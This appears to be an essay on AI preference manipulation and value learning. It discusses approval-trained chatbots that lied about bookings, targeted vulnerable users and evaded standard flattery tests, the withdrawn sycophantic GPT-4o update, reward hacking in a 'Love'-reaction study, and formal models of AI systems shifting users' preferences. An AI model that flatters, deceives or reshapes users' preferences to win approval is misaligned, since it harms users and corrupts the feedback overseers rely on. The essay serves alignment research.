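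Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was another way to influence their approval.

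Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored about the same as before training. Adding safety data improved models' scores on these tests but did not make them much less harmful.

This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to influence users' feedback through what it says, even if this works on only a small minority of them. But the simulated users reacted as the researchers' prompts directed, so it isn't evidence that a chatbot changed anyone's preferences. In the therapy and political settings, the model could get good feedback without changing what users wanted, by telling them what they already wanted to hear. The advice setting comes closest to the theoretical problem, because the model changed what users did in order to get better feedback later. However, Williams and colleagues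 call that setup unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always enjoyed it.

### Evidence from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

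The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

Before the release, OpenAI had A/B tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good too, though none of those used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

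Users' approval was therefore part of the training reward and also helped persuade the company to release the update. Even if developers removed ratings from the reward, choosing between finished models by their ratings would still favour models that please people.

The episode shows that people may approve of answers that don't serve them well. It doesn't show that the model changed their preferences, because OpenAI didn't report measuring what users wanted before and after using it. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how interactions change over time.

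*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives clearer evidence about approval, from a larger test. Its reward model predicts whether a user will react to a message with "Love". The researchers trained two chatbots to score well on this prediction, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared them with a version that ignored it. They assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

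People reacted with "Love" more often when training gave more weight to the predicted reaction. But the aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a friendly goodbye. The researchers regarded this as reward hacking and concluded that their signal mainly affected the chatbot's personality.

Because the researchers assigned users at random, the test shows that training caused the rise in approval, but not that users came to want different things. A person who sends a heart in reply to "Goodbye, it was lovely talking to you!" may have liked friendly goodbyes all along. The test also shows the limits of keeping a reward model separate from the people it describes, since the chatbots could exploit the difference between a "Love" reaction and a useful answer without changing anyone's tastes.

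### Promising to satisfy later approval

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by asking the AI to do whatever people will approve of later, once they have seen the results. This would let people change their minds and discourage tricks that they soon discover. But the AI would then be optimising a future judgement, which it could influence before people make it.

*Value learners & wireheading* discusses a small example in which an AI has to flag every 9 in a set of handwritten digits. People tell it which answers were right, and these corrections update the utility function that scores each answer between −1 and 1. A learner in Dewey's style might judge its actions by the utility function it expects to have at some future time. The paper suggests testing such designs by imagining a magic button that rewrites people's brains. If the AI expects to gain by pressing the button, the design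 has a problem.

Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 images right. With honest corrections, it scores 900 − 100 = 800. If it could press the button and make people believe that every answer was right, it would score 1,000, gaining 200 points without getting any better at recognising digits. An AI that treated people's corrections as evidence about the actual digits would gain nothing by pressing the button.

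The digits are also an easier case than most human goals, because people can check them against facts that the AI's arguments don't change. If someone asks for career advice, their later approval may depend on tastes and beliefs that the advice helped to form. They may approve because they learned more about the work, or because the AI discouraged them from considering alternatives. A promise to satisfy later approval rewards the AI equally in both cases. Which of a person's changing preferences should count is a separate question, but a designer can't answer it by deferring to whichever preferences the AI produces.

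The forum post proposes that the AI predict future updates with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The model need not be accurate, because its purpose is to remove the incentive to influence the updates. The AI would still want to learn, for instance by playing practice rounds that improve its utility function without affecting its score. The proposal works like a path-specific objective.

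MONA removes the incentive differently, because its overseer approves actions before seeing the results.

### From planning agents to trained systems

The proofs about value learners apply to agents that have a prior over θ, update it by Bayes's rule and choose the best policy. A chatbot trained on ratings might not have such a prior, so we can't use conservation of expected evidence to predict how it will behave.

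The analysis of causal paths carries over better because it can describe the reward that training provides. Training gives a system no credit for influencing people's preferences unless that influence affects the reward. When it does, training can strengthen whatever behaviour produced the influence, even if the system never plans to manipulate anyone. Everitt and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that a system might exploit its reward without advanced causal reasoning.

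Ward and colleagues propose identifying decisions in a trained system by asking whether retraining would produce a different network if people changed how they give feedback. Rewarding different behaviour would produce different weights, so the network's internal workings respond to the feedback. We can therefore treat those workings as a decision in a causal diagram, even though nobody saw the network deliberate.

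A trained system's written reasoning may not reveal which path shaped the system. Williams and colleagues prompted one of their therapy models to reason privately before answering, which it had not done in training. Its reasoning almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, though training had rewarded the model for good ratings. The researchers caution that these explanations may not show how it reached its answers.

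A path also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that exploits it. The system has to try the behaviour, and the training method has to credit that behaviour for the result. Williams and colleagues tested conversations of up to ten turns, which might have given a model more opportunity to manipulate users. They found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns. Because training was unstable, they attributed the lack of an increase to a weak training method, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

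Conversely, removing a path doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A system may have learned to flatter from its original training data, or it may apply a habit learned in one setting to another. Everitt and colleagues consider only whether the reward encourages the right behaviour, not whether the trained system pursues that reward. Their diagrams also describe agents that act in the environment that provides their rewards. They expect many of the results to apply in some form when data collection and training are separate, but they have not worked out the details.

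### Which schemes break the condition

In the table, a scheme meets the causal condition if the system's actions can't change the reward function or judgement that determines its score.

| Scheme | What it optimises | What lies on the path from action to score | Behaviour the path rewards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey's learner with a causal model and fixed θ | An unknown utility function that was settled beforehand | People's words, but only as evidence | Getting informative answers | Meets the condition if the model is right |
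| Dewey's learner with stipulated probabilities | The utility function that people's words select | The record, and whatever affects it | Producing convenient words | Breaks it |
| Feedback with a frozen reward model | A score fitted to past judgements | Only the system's output, if it can't tamper with the model | Output that would have convinced past evaluators | Meets it, but inherits the evaluators' mistakes |
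| Feedback with an updated reward model | Scores from a model that learns from reactions to the system | Evaluators' preferences and beliefs, and the record | Shaping later judgements, if training counts later scores | Breaks it |
| Feedback with a helper AI | The judgement of a person whom the helper advises | The person's preferences and beliefs, and the helper's advice | Convincing both the person and the helper | Breaks it, though deception may be harder |
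| Training directly on users' approval | Ratings or reactions | Users' preferences and beliefs, and the record | Flattery, deception and targeting of vulnerable users, as well as useful answers | Breaks it |
| Recommender trained on engagement | Clicks or viewing time | Users' preferences, moods and habits | Making users easier to engage, as well as finding what they want | Breaks it |
| Continuously updated personal profile | Fit to a profile learned from the user's reactions | The user's preferences and behaviour, and the profile | Making the user easier to satisfy, if training counts later engagement | Breaks it if training counts later engagement |
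| Satisfying later approval | A future judgement | Everything that shapes the person before then | Producing a person who will approve | Breaks it unless planning leaves out the AI's influence on the judgement |

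## When human preferences do change

A designer can leave every arrow into θ out of an agent's model, but people will still form and change their preferences, partly through dealing with the agent. Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence of this from psychology and economics in *Constructive Alignment*. Adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and social approval, while older people increasingly put meaningful relationships first. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, mainly when their original preference was weak. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. More people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the odds are the same.

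Including the arrow from actions to preferences in the model can give the agent a reason to change people's preferences, but leaving it out makes the model wrong about people. Suppose a robot assumes that its guest's taste is fixed and that each answer is 90% reliable. The guest asks for dish A at ten dinners, then comes to prefer B and asks for B at the next ten. The robot treats the conflicting answers as noise, so they cancel out and leave its probability that the guest prefers A at 0.5. Because a correct guess of A is worth more than a correct guess of B, the robot serves A, even though the guest now plainly wants B.

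### Counting the earlier or the later preference

The designer can let preferences change and still keep one causally prior to the robot's actions by indexing θ by time. Let θ₀ be what a guest wants on arrival and θ₁ what the same guest wants when the food arrives. The robot's actions can affect θ₁ but not θ₀.

In the earlier dinner example, half the guests want A (worth 10) and half want B (worth 6). If the robot also has an action that makes every guest want A, it takes that action and then serves A to everyone.

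| Plan | Scored by what guests wanted on arrival | Scored by what they want when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the neutral question and serve accordingly | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Convert everyone to A and serve A | 5 | 10 |

Conversion gains 2.8 points if the designer defines θ as the guest's later preference and loses 2.2 if the designer defines it as the earlier one. That choice is the only difference between the two cases. In both, the robot's beliefs are accurate and every converted guest enjoys the meal.

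Averaging the earlier and later preferences doesn't help much. If the later preference gets a weight of *w* and the earlier one gets the rest, conversion is worth 5 + 5*w*, which is more than the neutral question is worth once *w* exceeds 0.44. Equal weights therefore still produce a robot that converts its guests.

The causal condition favours a person's earlier preference, θ₀, because the robot cannot change it. This reason concerns the robot's incentives, and doesn't show that the earlier preference is the one that ought to count.

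### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a general model of this problem. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
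- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to a step from s to s′ by action a

The transition function T lets the AI's action affect what the person wants next, which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not allow. A cognitive state covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards cannot reliably separate them. A change in the cognitive state θ may therefore mean only that someone has learned a new fact. The model's main novelty is that a person can score the same step differently in different cognitive states. If no policy is best under all the reward functions that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively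 ambiguous*.

In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. His rewards for each step are:

| Action | Natural Bob | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob also has preferences about what the other should see. Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and conspiracy-theorist Bob wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing them.

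Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps. Natural Bob scores constant inaction at 30 and constant exposure at −300, while conspiracy-theorist Bob scores them at −300 and 300. If Bob judges each step by the preferences he has then, inaction scores 30 and exposure scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With only two steps, inaction would score 20 and exposure 0, so converting Bob scores higher than inaction only once there is a third step.

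### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which reward function should count.

| Notion | What scores each step | What the best policy does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reward function he has at that step | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The one he has at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step |
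| Initial reward | The one he had at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Natural-shifts reward | The one he would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one he has at that step, but the AI must not alter how his reward function develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The one he has at that step, with no credit for later steps | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one already |
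| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | All the ones he could come to have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone |

Real-time and final reward break the causal condition, since the AI can change the function that scores it. Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it, and recommenders trained on engagement come close to using it. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which one action permanently switches a person from one reward function to another. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it. For instance, suppose the robot gets 6 points a dinner from a regular guest who wants B, and 10 from the same guest converted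 to A. If the robot loses 20 points by converting the guest, its total is still higher from the sixth dinner onwards.

One argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the rule ignores what they thought beforehand, so nothing in it discourages the AI from changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to standard training on human feedback, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it.

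The other six rules don't reward the AI for moving people to a reward function that gives it a higher score, but they have other faults. Initial reward can cause *lock-in*, in which an AI holds someone to a reward function they would otherwise have abandoned. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and recovers by chance, an AI that serves his initial reward function will convert him back. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's first preferences may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would later have questioned.

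Optimizing initial reward can also lead an AI to change people while pursuing its goal. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps him writing because the original Derek would have approved. His change of heart is a side effect of the plan and earns the AI no reward.

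Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by following the changes in preferences that would have happened without the AI. Counterfactual reward learning works this way if its default policy is to do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives here too. This rule doesn't save Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. An AI following it also doesn't help people develop further than they would have by themselves. Constrained real-time reward would save Derek, because it forbids any influence on his reward function. But in most of the paper's examples this leaves inaction as the only choice, and a tutor or therapist can do little good without changing people.

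Myopic reward removes the incentive to pursue plans whose benefits come later, but it also leaves out later harms. In another of the paper's examples, users enjoy clickbait and then lose trust in the site. An AI that looks one step ahead serves the clickbait, whereas one that looks further ahead can take the lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

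Privileged reward works if the designer picks a good reward function, so the whole difficulty is in choosing one. One candidate is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person into that state to find out what they would want.

The last rule, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. It first requires a policy π to be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

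expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ

From the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. The AI may then influence people, but only in ways that none of their possible selves would consider worse than inaction. The drawback is that any one self can veto a plan. Natural Bob scores three steps of inaction at 30, and a single conspiracy theory lowers this to −80, so the AI must do nothing even though the conspiracy theorist scores inaction at −300. The rule can become stricter as the AI becomes more capable, because an AI that could bring about more cognitive states has more selves to satisfy.

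These small examples, with numbers the researchers chose, prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. The rules fail in them even though the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, so better learning alone would not remove the difficulty.

### Two cases with the same numbers

The paper also gives the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want a nudge, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. This example has the same mathematical structure and reward values as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories".

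Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the structure of the DR-MDP can produce both results, because the two cases have the same structure. A fuller model might separate them, for example by including whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people in an open-ended setting such as social media, where any choice of content will influence users somehow.

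A single reward function can treat a person's mood and tastes as part of the state of the world, but its designer still has to choose which tastes count. If the function scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, it is the same as real-time reward. Any other version requires the designer to decide whose tastes to use instead.

Someone who accepts real-time reward and concludes that Bob is better off converted is assuming that natural Bob's −100 and the conspiracy theorist's 100 are on the same scale and can be added. If natural Bob knew how the AI would use his score, he could report −1,000 to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in reply. The weighted compromise in the dinner example has the same weakness.

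Philosophers face a similar question about how a person should choose for future selves who will want different things. Carroll and colleagues point to Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* and to work on transformative experiences by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. The right rule for an AI depends on what is good for someone whose self changes, and Carroll and colleagues describe that debate as unsettled.

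### Does something fixed lie behind the changes?

If a person's changing preferences all expressed a deeper, unchanging value, an AI could learn that value by treating the preferences as evidence of it. Commenters on Armstrong's post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* mainly discussed whether such a value exists before people act.

The reader who opened it sketched two positions, to check which one had motivated Armstrong. An optimist (the reader's examples were Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell) would say that the initial state of the world already determines what people truly value. Inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version assume this, so on this view Armstrong's more general framework would be unnecessary. A pessimist would answer that people construct their ultimate values over time, through reflection. A model in which those values cause present behaviour would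 then learn the wrong ones. The AI would have to interpret people instead of discovering a fact about their past, and somehow avoid influencing the result.

A different reader challenged the pessimist's claim, replying that values are already implicit in the brain's algorithm. One could interpret the same algorithm as pursuing several incompatible goals, but some interpretations are more natural than others, and a preference for simplicity should pick out those we would accept. The challenger also asked why anybody should care about the result of a long reflection if their values appear only at the end of it. Anyone who does care must already have a value that makes the result important to them.

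The opening reader then conceded having confused two distinctions and restated the case in terms of narrow and ambitious values. Narrow values concern such things as having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems. Ambitious values concern how the universe should go in the long run, and reflection has to make them coherent. The reader drew the causal structure as:

- algorithm → behaviour
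- algorithm → ambitious values

Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that values cause behaviour. The reader argues that this is wrong for ambitious values, since the conclusions someone reaches by reflecting in the future cannot cause what they do today. The reader counts caring about one's own reflection as a narrow value, which people can already have.

Armstrong mostly agreed with the reader who opened the discussion. He thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was unbiased in principle but not in practice, for roughly similar reasons. But he distinguished the two kinds of value differently. In his view, narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while the result of ambitious learning depends on the details.

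Behaviour can be evidence of people's ambitious values even though those values don't cause it, because the two share a cause. Reflection is a greater threat to value learning because it takes time. An AI that talks to people during that time can influence their reflection, and through it their ambitious values.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives some support to the view that values exist in advance. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts about how a person would judge an outcome if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wants no scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this value from more basic ones, such as health.

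This works for scorpions because people would reach the same judgement however they came to consider the matter. Moral and political questions may be different. A participant in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* thought it obvious that they might have ended up with different values if they had read Eliezer Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after. If so, the values a person reaches on reflection can depend on the order in which they meet the arguments. An AI that chooses the order then chooses among those values, just as the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask. The participant hoped that order would rarely decide anything very important, as long as no outside force was pushing for a particular result.

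Armstrong is less hopeful. He regards human values as underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation, and thinks that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any set of values.

### Fixing preferences at a date

Without an agreed value behind the changes, designers might choose a date and have the AI serve the preferences people had then. This satisfies the causal condition but risks locking in mistakes. Updating the preferences from time to time doesn't reliably remove that risk. For example, if an AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist for a year, he may tell its developers that he wants to remain one.

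Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which neither date is clearly right. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If her preferences at the earlier date count, the assistant protects her from temptation, but it would also hold her to the rule after a considered change of mind. If her preferences at the later date count, her precaution has no effect. An assistant that gains from her later satisfaction might even find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well.

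The longer an AI relies on preferences measured on a fixed date, the more outdated they can become. A dinner guest loses little if a robot serves what they wanted on arrival, but few people would want a household robot to serve the tastes they had twenty years ago. A designer could therefore set a new date at the start of each short task and give the AI no credit for anything that happens in later tasks. This limits how outdated the preferences can become without rewarding the AI for changing them, though small side effects on people's tastes could still add up across tasks.

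### Preferences about how to change

People also have preferences about how their preferences should change. A guest may be happy to discover a new favourite dish but object to a robot that deliberately changes their taste. Suppose the robot serves the guest's later taste and loses *c* points for converting someone who objects. Conversion is then worth 10 − *c*, so the robot will ask the neutral question instead if *c* is greater than 2.8.

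But the conversion might also stop the guest from minding being converted. If the penalty depends on the guest's later attitude, it then disappears, and conversion is worth 10 again. The designer has to base the penalty on the guest's attitude on arrival, even while serving their later taste. This fixes the rules for changing tastes at arrival but lets the tastes themselves change, so it locks in less than fixing everything would. A DR-MDP can express such rules only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that a reward function can also score the change from one reward function to another.

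A similar idea came up in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a utility function that captures what people care about so well that an AI could use it to outdo them. One participant proposed doing this in two stages. The AI would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. They might want a safe place to think and talk, with help from the AI but no strong pressure from it or anything else. The AI would then predict the lives that meet this description and learn the full utility function from those lives alone. The first stage relies on narrow values that people already have, which fits the view that caring about one's own reflection is a narrow value.

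The post's author replied that this assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. People might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would do better to let the AI argue with them about their values. The participant agreed that such mistakes were almost certain, and said they wanted this freedom only because they knew of no safe way to let an AI persuade them. The author thought the result might still be close enough to the truth to lead to a great future. That seems a fair defence against small mistakes, but it works only if people's present preferences about reflection are clear enough for the AI to follow.

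### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

The cases of Bob and Diana show that approval alone cannot determine whether influence is legitimate. Both object beforehand and approve afterwards, with equal strength. If nudging Diana is right but converting Bob is wrong, the difference must lie in how the change comes about or in what it leads to.

Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already draw such distinctions. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance. Public health campaigns treat a taste for smoking as a legitimate target because addiction and misinformation helped form it. Rules on informed consent separate a patient's autonomous preferences from those caused by coercion or illness.

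Kanwal and Tran work along the same lines as Carroll and colleagues, but they aim to control how preferences themselves develop. They want AI systems to influence people only in ways that keep their values coherent, endorsed on reflection and grounded in knowledge, protect them from manipulation, and leave them able to act under uncertainty. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The layers help with Diana's case, because her wish to stay on the sofa is a passing want that may conflict with a lasting goal. The requirement that values be grounded in knowledge helps with Bob's case if the theories are false.

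Someone still has to apply these standards. A rule against manipulation requires a way to tell manipulation from legitimate influence, which is the distinction the designer is trying to draw in the first place. If developers measure endorsement by asking people whether they endorse a change, the AI can influence their answers too. The standard of legitimacy must therefore also be causally prior to the AI's actions, or the AI may gain by changing what people regard as legitimate.

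Armstrong has proposed a way to test, without using moral standards, for signs that the AI's own scoring has determined what people end up wanting. He suggests that in an honest learning process, people's final values should not depend sensitively on the values the AI starts with.

Suppose the dinner robot can make guests prefer either dish, and it scores each outcome by the preference they end up with. Suppose also that every outcome in which guests want B gets 5 extra points, whichever dish they are served.

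| Plan | Original scores | With the extra 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the neutral question and serve accordingly | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Convert everyone to A and serve A | 10 | 10 |
| Convert everyone to B and serve B | 6 | 11 |

A robot that cannot change tastes gets the bonus from half its guests whatever it does, so it still asks the neutral question, and its guests still want what they wanted before. The robot that can convert people switches from making everyone want A to making everyone want B. Because the bonus has nothing to do with the guests, this switch shows that the robot is manipulating them.

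Armstrong also found a way for manipulation to pass the test. An AI could make people agree to anything it suggests. Such people are easy to satisfy under almost any scoring, so the AI would change them in the same way whatever values it started with, and the test would not detect the manipulation.
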